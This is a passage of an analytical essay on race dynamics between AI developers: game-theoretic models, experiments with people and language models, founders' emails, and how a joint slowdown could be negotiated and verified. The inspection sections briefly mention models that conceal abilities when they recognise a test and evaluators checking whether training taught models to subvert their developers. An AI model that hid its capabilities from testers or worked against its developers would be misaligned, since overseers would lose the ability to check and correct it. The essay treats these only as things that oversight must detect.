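Tan assumes that a firm's rival will deploy whatever the firm does, at the same risk, so the size of the disaster makes no difference to the firm's choice. The same is true in the one-shot game when the rival is certain to race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, however, what a firm does affects what its rival does next, so holding back can prevent the disaster.

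Suppose we change Tan's example so that the rival might also wait, and both get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting is then better than deploying once the probability that the rival waits exceeds 35 percent. If the loss from the disaster is 1,000, the threshold falls to 3.5 percent. A worse disaster now makes restraint easier, as it does for Fudenberg and Koh.

The two models also differ over what the loser gets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind keeps earning and can catch up, while Tan's follower usually gets nothing. Dividing the prize more evenly would remove the suicide region, but in the example, competition would keep causing deployments that leave the two players worse off overall until the second-placed player received about 49 percent of the prize. Tan also accepts that reliable monitoring could reduce the pressure to race early on, when it shows that a rival is far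 from being able to deploy. Near the end, it could instead prompt a laggard to rush out an unsafe system before it loses.

Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because they leave the winner's prize intact. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident can help slow it if it convinces firms that the hazard is higher than they thought. The attack on Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind, but the companies have not adopted a common limit on speed. They respond quickly to one another's statements, but nobody has yet shown that they would do the same when a rival speeds up or slows down.

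### How people play

Few experiments have put people in a race of this kind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them one step forward, or UNSAFE, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each round after the fifth had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

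Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. A winner who had chosen UNSAFE every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

From the second round on, people chose UNSAFE 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60, and 56.4 percent when it was 90. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble also did not predict how they played.

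The risk may have made so little difference because the rules reward even the smallest lead generously. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player who chooses UNSAFE just once wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from staying safe throughout.

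The odds that a player chose UNSAFE were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the round before. Fudenberg and Koh's firms rely on this kind of reaction to sustain a joint slowdown, but it can also keep two players in unsafe development. The experiment cannot show that one player's choice caused the other's, and Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their planned tests had failed.

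The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen SAFE, the one behind was more likely to switch to UNSAFE, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, the estimates are reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

The game also leaves out the shared catastrophe. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and the loser is not harmed. The players could not talk, make promises or call in an inspector. The results are some evidence of how people react to a pushy rival, but little evidence of whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster that would hurt them both.

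### How language models play

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the two-player race with the same three levels of maximum risk. The table shows how often six of the seven models in their main comparison chose UNSAFE in the first five rounds. The seventh, another Gemini model, fell between the two in the table.

| Player | Share of UNSAFE choices |
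|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Players also differed in ways these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its choices were much closer than people's to the theoretical benchmark that Pham and colleagues used, in which unsafe play falls from 99 percent at the lowest risk to 2 percent at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but nothing the researchers measured predicted its choices well. People varied far more among themselves than most of the models did.

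The models' choices may have involved little strategy. The researchers tested only one model's understanding of the game, and that model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Giving it a card with the arithmetic already done raised its share of UNSAFE choices from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules had not changed.

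The prompt had an even larger effect. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its share of UNSAFE choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that let AI agents make such decisions could therefore get a cautious or a risky policy by changing one sentence of the prompt, and the results can't be used to predict what the people who run AI companies would do.

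Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time, so neither chose it steadily more often as the number of players grew. These pilots were small, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the results can't isolate the effect of competition.

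### More than two firms

The number of rivals also matters in the theory. Suppose a third firm joined Fudenberg and Koh's main example and reduced the others' profits as much as the second does. If all three raced at the same speed, their gains would cancel out, so they would do better pacing together than racing together at any hazard above zero. The upper cutoff would stay at 1.0, because each firm would still gain just as much from its own speed. More competition would therefore strengthen the firms' shared interest in slowing down, but it wouldn't make any of them more willing to slow down alone.

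It would also make the arrangement more fragile. If a single breach sets off a race, the arrangement holds only if every developer keeps to the pace. For a developer with four rivals, each 90 percent likely to do so, the chance that all four will is only 66 percent. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that any number of firms will stop in time if each sees immediately when another has stopped, but their results on slow news and distrust cover only two firms. A developer outside the arrangement, in China or elsewhere, could have the same effect as the type of firm that never stops.

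In these models, both firms agree about how dangerous the race is. Disagreement would cause the same trouble here as in the one-shot game. Real developers would also have to agree on how far safety work has progressed. A company that thinks its safeguards are ahead of its AI systems' capabilities could speed up in good faith, and its rival would see that as a breach.

The model also simplifies by treating the speed of safety research as fixed. Developers could move staff and chips from capabilities to safety, which would raise *g* and make pacing more attractive. But some safety research requires studying advanced models, which is why Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. A pause would only delay the risks if safety research stopped advancing when capabilities did.

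Whether rivals slow down also depends on where the danger comes from. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if the second firm's AI adds to the risk, a firm that stops first makes the race safer for those still in it and may encourage them to continue longer. They also consider risk that is permanent once created. Firms then care about how much risk further development would add, so a high risk that is no longer rising does not restrain them. A uniformly higher risk even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

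## Why would a developer that fears AI still want to be first?

In the last section's main models, firms raced or slowed down for profit. A developer that mainly wants to prevent a disaster may race too, if it believes somebody will build powerful AI anyway and its rivals would be less careful. Sam Altman put this idea to Elon Musk in May 2015, about six months before they launched OpenAI. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

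### Better us than them

Suppose a rival working alone would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a new developer believes its own chance would be 10 percent. If the new developer enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk is the average of the two, or 15 percent. But competition makes both developers hurry, which adds *x* percentage points, so entering lowers the risk only if *x* is below 5.

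The break-even figure is the newcomer's chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the two risks. Late entrants have a weaker case because they are less likely to win. Suppose a fourth developer with a 10 percent risk joins three equally strong rivals, each with a 20 percent risk. It has a one in four chance of winning, so its entry does harm if the added haste raises the risk by more than 2.5 points.

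A Small cut in safety research may be enough to add 5 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Tan assumes that this risk shrinks exponentially with the time spent on safety research. On that assumption, if competition cut both developers' research time by about 16 percent, the average risk would rise from 15 to 20 percent, erasing the benefit of entering. Nobody has measured such a curve for real AI systems.

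A newcomer can also make its rival safer, which is the idea behind Amodei's "race to the top". If Anthropic's example lowered a rival's risk from 20 to 14 percent, the average risk of the two would be 12 percent, and entry would help as long as haste added less than 8 points to that average. There is some evidence for this effect. Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, and Altman made the same promise within hours.

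A developer that was wrong to enter the race can still be right to stay in it, because leaving may not undo the harm of entering. Suppose haste adds 8 points, bringing the total risk to 23 percent, so the newcomer should have stayed out. If it now leaves and its rival relaxes, the risk falls back to 20 percent. But if the rival has other competitors and keeps up the new pace, the risk rises to 28 percent, because the more dangerous developer is now sure to win and is still in a hurry.

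### When both developers think they are safer

The calculation goes wrong when both developers make it. Suppose A and B each believe that their own risk is 10 percent, that the other's is 20 percent, and that haste adds 3 points. Each expects its participation to cut the risk from 20 percent to 18, so both take part, but they can't both be the safer one. The table shows the risk for three possible sets of true figures.

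| True risk from A and from B | A alone | B alone | Both racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 15% and 15% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| 20% and 10% | 20% | 10% | 18% |

In the top row, A is right and B is wrong, and B's participation raises the risk from 10 to 18 percent. In the middle row, both are wrong, and the world would be safer if either of them stayed out.

Tan calls the formal version of this problem the Saviour's Trap. In his basic model, the two developers' systems are equally likely to be safe, and the size of the disaster has no effect on which developer wants to deploy first. He then supposes that a developer thinks its own AI is safe with probability *a* and its rival's with a lower probability, *b*. If the winner takes a prize worth *V*, deploying costs *I*, and a disaster costs each of them *D*, then going first is better than letting the rival go first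 by

*aV* − *I* + *D*(*a* − *b*).

The last term is the "saviour premium", the harm that the developer expects to prevent by keeping its rival from deploying. In the last section's example, deploying costs 1, a disaster costs 100, and both systems are 80 percent safe, so a developer wants to go first only if the prize is worth more than 1.25. If it thinks its own system is 90 percent safe and its rival's is still 80 percent safe, the premium is 10. It then wants to go first even if the prize is worth nothing, because it expects −11 from deploying and −20 from letting its rival deploy. If the disaster costs 1,000, the premium rises to 100. In this model, the more a developer fears disaster, the more it wants to deploy first, provided it thinks its own system is safer.

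Tan cites the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman as evidence that real developers reason this way. Altman's fit least well, because his arguments don't require OpenAI to be better than its rivals at technical safety. He has argued that releasing AI in steps lets society get used to it, and that AI led by democracies is the best protection against an authoritarian version.

### Can both sides be reasonable?

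In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot go on disagreeing like this if four conditions hold. They must have the same prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities if neither had seen any private evidence. They must revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Each must know what kinds of evidence the other might have received, and their final probabilities must be common knowledge. Those final probabilities are then equal, even though the two people have different private evidence.

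Suppose A and B know that one of them has a risk of 10 percent and the other 20, and at first each is equally likely to be the safer one. Each runs a private test that identifies the safer developer 70 percent of the time. A's test favours A and B's favours B, so each is 70 percent confident that it is safer. If both honestly announce their confidence, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, and both return to 50 percent. Each now expects the same risk from its rival as from itself, so entering the race is harmful if it causes any haste.

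The developers do not have to end up at even odds. If both knew that A's test was right 80 percent of the time, they would agree that there was a 63 percent chance that A was safer, and B would have to accept that it was probably the more dangerous of the two.

Real developers have kept disagreeing for a decade, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail. Having seen different evidence can explain their disagreement only if each side is unsure what the other believes. That is plausible, because a company that calls itself careful is also advertising, and its rivals can discount what it says. If this uncertainty is the main cause, the disagreement should shrink as evaluators with inside access to several companies publish comparable findings.

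The developers may also start from different assumptions about what makes AI safe. They may disagree, for example, about whether early release exposes faults in time to fix them or only spreads them. Shared evidence settles such disputes slowly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and found different faults in each, and a person could accept all the findings and still judge either company to be the safer one.

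The remaining explanation is that people judge themselves too kindly. Founders rarely conclude that a rival is safer than they are, which suggests that honest mistakes aren't the only cause. But this pattern could appear even if nobody was biased, because people who think a rival is safer tend to work for it rather than found a company, as Jacob Coxon did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. Founders would still have a reason to doubt themselves, because the people who most overrate their own carefulness are the most likely to start a company. Tan connects this to what Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several people can take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits tends to take it.

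### What OpenAI's founders wrote

OpenAI's early emails show both the fear of a rival and the effect of entering the race. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news if it won. He was answering a question about salaries, and he advised paying more. Earlier, on the day OpenAI launched, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's pay by $100,000 each. Higher pay doesn't make AI dangerous, but OpenAI had intensified the competition from its first day.

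The founders also heard early that their plan might backfire. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court documents, warned Musk that making AI open source "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing its science helped with recruitment in the meantime. His reply did not address whether another well-funded laboratory would speed up the race.

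By 2017 the founders were applying the argument to one another. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a message in which Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that giving Musk the control he was demanding would be a bad idea for the same reason, since he could then become a dictator himself. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions.

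In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that "we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety", at least in broad strokes, within three years. He added that it didn't matter who won if everyone died. His three-year forecast was badly wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios. Brockman's confidence is the clearest sign in these emails of a developer overrating itself, though he was also trying to keep a major donor.

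That caution applies to much of the correspondence. The emails were private, which makes them better evidence of their writers' fears than a press release would be. But Altman and Brockman needed Musk's money, and OpenAI chose which of the later messages to publish while Musk was suing it. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), so the trial did not settle who had been faithful to the founding purpose.

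Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company in 2021, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. They presented their companies as safer alternatives, but each one also gave the existing developers another rival.

### Anthropic's bet and Coxon's resignation

Anthropic describes its position as a "calculated bet". In a passage quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika, the company says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic has also long argued that it needs the most capable models to study their dangers.

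Coxon rejected this bet when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In the thread that Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He thought trying to solve alignment at racing speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

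His complaint was more about the race than about Anthropic's conduct so far. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that pressure to race forces people to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. In other words, he suspected that his colleagues overestimated the danger from rivals and underestimated the danger that haste would add. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which suggests he meant it, although his four months there were a short time in which to judge the company.

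Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety lead who put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, wrote in the same reply to Coxon that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, another research leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, the blogger paddo noted in *I Agree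 With Jacob* (2026).

Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) mentions that sceptics have long suspected companies of advertising the dangers of AI to make their products seem powerful. That is hard to believe of a safety lead who publicly admits that his employer has no plan. But the admission also weakens the case for being first. Hubinger's figure covers AI from every developer, whereas the "better us" argument depends on the difference in risk between one developer and another. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, that difference may be small even though the danger is large. If the risk were 55 percent with Anthropic first and 60 percent with its rival first, an even chance of winning would lower the overall risk from 60 percent to 57.5. The benefit would disappear if haste added 2.5 points.

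A defender of Anthropic could reply that a careful developer is more likely to notice that its methods are failing and stop, as Amodei has said Anthropic would. That could keep the gap wide, as long as Anthropic recognised when to stop and its rivals stopped too.

### Money, status, cures and values

Stanciuc calls the developers' situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody believes that stopping alone would help. The developers also have other reasons to want to win. Suppose the newcomer in the first example values winning safely at 10 and a disaster at −100. It will now enter even if haste adds as much as 9 points, where the limit was 5 before. Between 5 and 9 points, it knows that entering makes a disaster more likely.

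Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, at valuations that would make many of their employees rich. But a developer that cared only about safety would need a lot of money too. OpenAI's founders had concluded by 2017 that the computing power they needed would cost billions of dollars. The pursuit of revenue is therefore weak evidence of which motive comes first.

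Status is harder to document as a motive, but it appears in the emails. Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They wrote that Musk had said he needed the same title so that everyone would know who was in charge. A commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* suspects that such people want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it best, so they would have found some reason to start their own project. On that view, they would seldom seriously consider joining a rival to improve it. OpenAI's 2018 charter is some evidence against this suspicion, because it promised to assist a safer rival that was close to success.

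The hope of curing diseases and ending poverty is a respectable reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, and if safe AI could prevent all of those deaths, having it a year sooner would save 60 million lives. But an extra percentage point of extinction risk means more than 80 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today. By this crude measure, getting even such an AI a year sooner is not worth an extra point of risk. The benefits also don't explain why a developer must be first, since a rival's safe AI could cure the same diseases.

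Fear of a rival's values does explain why a developer that fears AI would want to be first. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. According to a newspaper account quoted in the comments on the archive, Page wanted digital minds to compete freely with humans and called Musk a "specieist" for taking the humans' side. A developer with such a fear would dread its rival's victory even if the rival's AI worked exactly as intended. Much of the American concern about China is of this kind. Aumann's theorem doesn't resolve this conflict because it concerns beliefs, and two developers could agree on every probability and still each want to win.

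### How far the argument goes

The best argument for a developer to stay in the race is that quitting would not stop the others. Its researchers would join competitors, and its cloud providers would rent the chips to another customer. The equally serious reply from critics is that this argument can justify any level of risk. A developer with a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster can defend racing by pointing to a rival with a 60 percent chance, and both can keep making the argument as the danger grows.

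Neither point gives a developer a reason to refuse a joint slowdown that it could rely on. Such a slowdown would reduce the risk from haste without letting the more dangerous side win. A developer that rejected one must have some other motive or think that delay itself does harm.

But a developer that believes its own system is safer needs to be much more confident that its rival will wait before waiting is the better choice. In the last section's version of Tan's example, where the prize was 10 and the rival might also wait, a developer did better to wait if it thought its rival was at least 35 percent likely to wait. If it believes its own system is 90 percent safe and its rival's only 80 percent, that threshold rises to 90 percent. Fearing a worse disaster lowers the threshold, but even with a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the developer needs to be 54 percent confident that its rival will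 wait, compared with 3.5 percent if it thought the two systems equally safe.

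## What stops developers from relying on a joint slowdown?

Political scientists have long faced a similar puzzle about war. Wars cost both sides lives and wealth, so two governments would do better to agree to the likely result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what keeps rational leaders from finding such a deal. He argued that explaining why war looked attractive to a leader is not enough, because there was usually a settlement that both sides would have preferred.

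The same reasoning applies to a race. Suppose one developer has a 70 percent chance of winning a prize worth 10, its rival has a 30 percent chance, and racing carries a 20 percent risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 5.6 to the leader and 2.4 to the rival, or 8 in all. If slowing down together removes the risk without shrinking the prize, they have 10 to share, and any deal that gives the leader between 5.6 and 7.6 and the rival the rest is better for both. Some such deal is possible unless the delay shrinks the prize by 2 or more.

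Fearon thought other scholars had been too quick to assume deadlock between states, where no agreement would be better for both sides. That assumption is easier to defend for AI developers, because a slowdown postpones real benefits. But developers who sincerely want a joint slowdown do have an agreement they would all prefer. Fearon's three possible explanations for why states fail to reach such agreements might also apply to them: each side has private information it has reason to misstate, each side will later have reason to break its promises, or the stakes cannot be divided.

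### Why a better deal can fail

Suppose the leader in the example privately knows that its chance of winning is 90 percent, while its rival believes the odds are even. The leader will accept nothing below 7.2 and the rival nothing below 4. These add up to 11.2, but only 10 is available. The leader could say how far ahead it is, but a developer with even odds would make the same claim to get better terms, so the rival has little reason to believe it.

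Anthropic's August risk report, which had a more confident public version, is an example. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that calling it roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. A developer has reasons to overstate such a figure to impress investors and gain leverage in a negotiation, or to understate it to reassure regulators. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its words for such reasons, but a rival could not rule it out.

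Even two developers who knew everything about each other might not trust each other's promises. Suppose that keeping a pause to its end is worth 5 to each of them, and that restarting in secret would be worth 3 today. Both will keep their word for now. But if new chips and ideas pile up during the pause, restarting might be worth 8 in six months. Both can foresee this, so each has a reason to break the agreement before the other does. Fearon explains preventive war in a similar way. A declining state that could otherwise live with a stronger neighbour may attack because the neighbour cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies his framework to AI and finds that hidden information and especially the inability to make binding promises create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

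A developer can scale back a commitment that no one can enforce. In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on narrower terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and hoped they would lead to what Altman had promised, but concluded that they fell short of it.

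Fearon's example of stakes that cannot be divided is which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He found indivisibility the least convincing of his explanations for war, because rivals can usually compensate the loser, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. AI developers could share profits, but control is harder to share. When OpenAI's founders fell out over who should run the company, only one of them could be chief executive, and Musk left the board in 2018. They could in principle have taken turns, but then whoever went first would have had to keep a promise to step down on time. Much of what looks indivisible could be shared if such promises could be enforced.

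### What a pause agreement would have to say

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, lists the company's requirements for a joint slowdown. Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark thought one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front.

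A joint slowdown must include every developer that could take the lead while the others wait. The agreement therefore has to define which developers are "near the frontier", and any definition will leave some developer just outside it.

The developers also have to agree on what to limit. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) say a limit could apply to the capabilities of models, the allocation of computing power, or the division of resources between running current models and developing new ones. A capability limit addresses the danger most directly, but it depends on tests that developers can dispute. Counting chips is easier than measuring capabilities, but a company that doubles the efficiency of its training methods gets twice as much from the same number of chips.

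Someone must then decide whether a developer has reached the limit. Anthropic and METR disagreed over Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Under a pause agreement, how a disagreement like that was resolved would determine whether several companies had to stop work.

The rule for ending a pause is just as open to abuse. If the pause ends on a fixed date, developers can stockpile chips and ideas, then advance quickly once it ends. If it ends when the safety problem is solved, the company with the most to gain from restarting has the strongest motive to declare it solved.

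In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested a possible judge. He proposed that the US government regulate AI roughly as it regulates aircraft, with qualified third parties testing the largest models for cyber risks, biological risks, loss of control and automated research. The government could block the release of a model that failed, subject to protections against political favouritism. But a developer can keep training a model and using it internally without releasing it. Whoever judges a pause would also need authority over unreleased models, and over companies in more than one country.

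### Why a clear trigger matters

People cooperate better to avoid a disaster when they know what threshold triggers it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. The students could announce targets and pledges first, but the pledges were not binding.

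Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips to avoid disaster. If the other nine members bought 15 each, the last student could buy 15 for €6, get €0.75 of that back, and save €15. Buying was therefore the best choice if the others bought, as in a stag hunt. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Within that range, one more €1 chip cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That chip was worth €0.20 to the student who bought it and €2 to the group, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

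Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, and it made little difference whether they knew the exact size of the loss. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). With the payoffs above, a player gains by buying the last chips only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. They found that behaviour changed markedly across such a dividing line. The students often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide.

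Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, so developers are in the same position as the students with the wide range. The experiments suggest that evidence of where a disaster begins will help them more than further evidence of how bad it would be. Developers could agree on a sharp line of their own, such as a test score. But while the students lost their money automatically, a developer that crossed the line would lose only what the others were willing to take away.

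Two other differences make the developers' problem harder. A developer that keeps going while others slow down may gain a lead, whereas no student could win a prize by holding back while the others paid. A generous student could also make up for a selfish one, but one reckless developer might cause a disaster however careful the rest were.

### What inspectors would need to see

Favaro and Clark argue that a joint slowdown would be harder to verify than nuclear arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors each kept permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory in the other's country. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and its chips are also used for ordinary commercial work. The treaty's methods and the trust behind them took decades to build.

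Inspectors of an AI slowdown would need several kinds of evidence, because each leaves a gap.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | A large training job on a company's known chips | Undeclared chips, or better methods that need fewer of them |
| Training runs | How fast a model is improving and what its training rewards | Runs outside the inspectors' agreed scope |
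| Internal models | Capabilities that the public has not seen | Abilities that a model conceals when it recognises a test |
| Staff and documents | Plans, incidents and the division of resources | Work at a partner company, or ideas that nobody wrote down |

Rivals might most easily accept monitoring of their computing use, because it need not reveal how their models work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, describes a system that would disclose only information the parties had agreed on in advance. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. In principle, engineers could add the system to existing AI hardware with off-the-shelf parts, but guards and inspectors would have to ensure the devices stayed correctly wired. The system can account only for chips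 in monitored buildings, so someone else, probably intelligence agencies, would have to find any unmonitored ones.

Inspecting training exposes more of a company's secrets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is in the evaluation business and wants this kind of access, but the incident supports its argument. In a separate proposal for assessing training runs, Apollo concedes that the work requires access to some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world. It also thinks the practice will work only if it becomes the norm, because otherwise a developer that cooperates would be exposing itself alone.

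The evaluators now working inside the companies are some way from being able to police a slowdown. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI's agreements are more specific. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether the company would notice if they tried. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model, its recorded attempts at tasks and the company's monitoring records.

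These questions are about safety, and OpenAI could do well on all of them while developing at full speed. An evaluator with broad access would probably notice a major training run on the company's main computers, because it would involve hundreds of people and a great many chips, but an evaluator who can see only one run cannot know what else the company is training.

Rivals must also learn what evaluators find. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. An unexplained refusal would alarm a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise, but would be hard to act on.

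Inspection can deter cheating without catching every violation, but weaker penalties require better inspection. If a developer would gain 3 units from an undetected secret restart and lose 6 if caught, it does better to comply once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. If the only punishment is that the others resume racing, it might lose just 1, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed three in four.

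### China and Amodei's limit

Rivals outside the agreement limit how much its members can slow down, which is why Amodei would have democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. Suppose that lead is seven months, the upper end of Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber capabilities. American developers could work at half speed for 14 months before Chinese developers caught up, but this would give them only seven extra months, less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

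The true lead may be longer, because American companies have much stronger models that they have not released. The lead could also outlast a slowdown of the same length. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have less capable American models to draw on. If Chinese developers lost half a month of progress for each month that American ones gave up, the Americans could give up 14 months before losing a seven-month lead. Amodei's own answer in November, as Mowshowitz summarises it, was that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

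US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected even that much. According to Axios, he said in September that "we can't pause because the Chinese won't pause" and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. China's foreign ministry gave him some support a few days later when it dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Berkowitz also found nobody in China who shared the American chief executives' second thoughts. Chinese observers had reasons to distrust Anthropic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company's June proposal came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

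But China was rejecting an essay by an American executive, and the US president rejected it too. No US government had offered a verified joint slowdown, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to one. Singer thinks China's reaction probably reflects its fear of American containment and could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

The two governments did talk about AI that autumn. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping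 AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

The talks are some evidence that China will discuss the dangers of AI, but little evidence that it would slow down, because neither side is known to have proposed a limit on the speed of development. A channel for reporting incidents could still help with a later agreement, since each government would learn whether the other reports its failures honestly.

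### New entrants and open models

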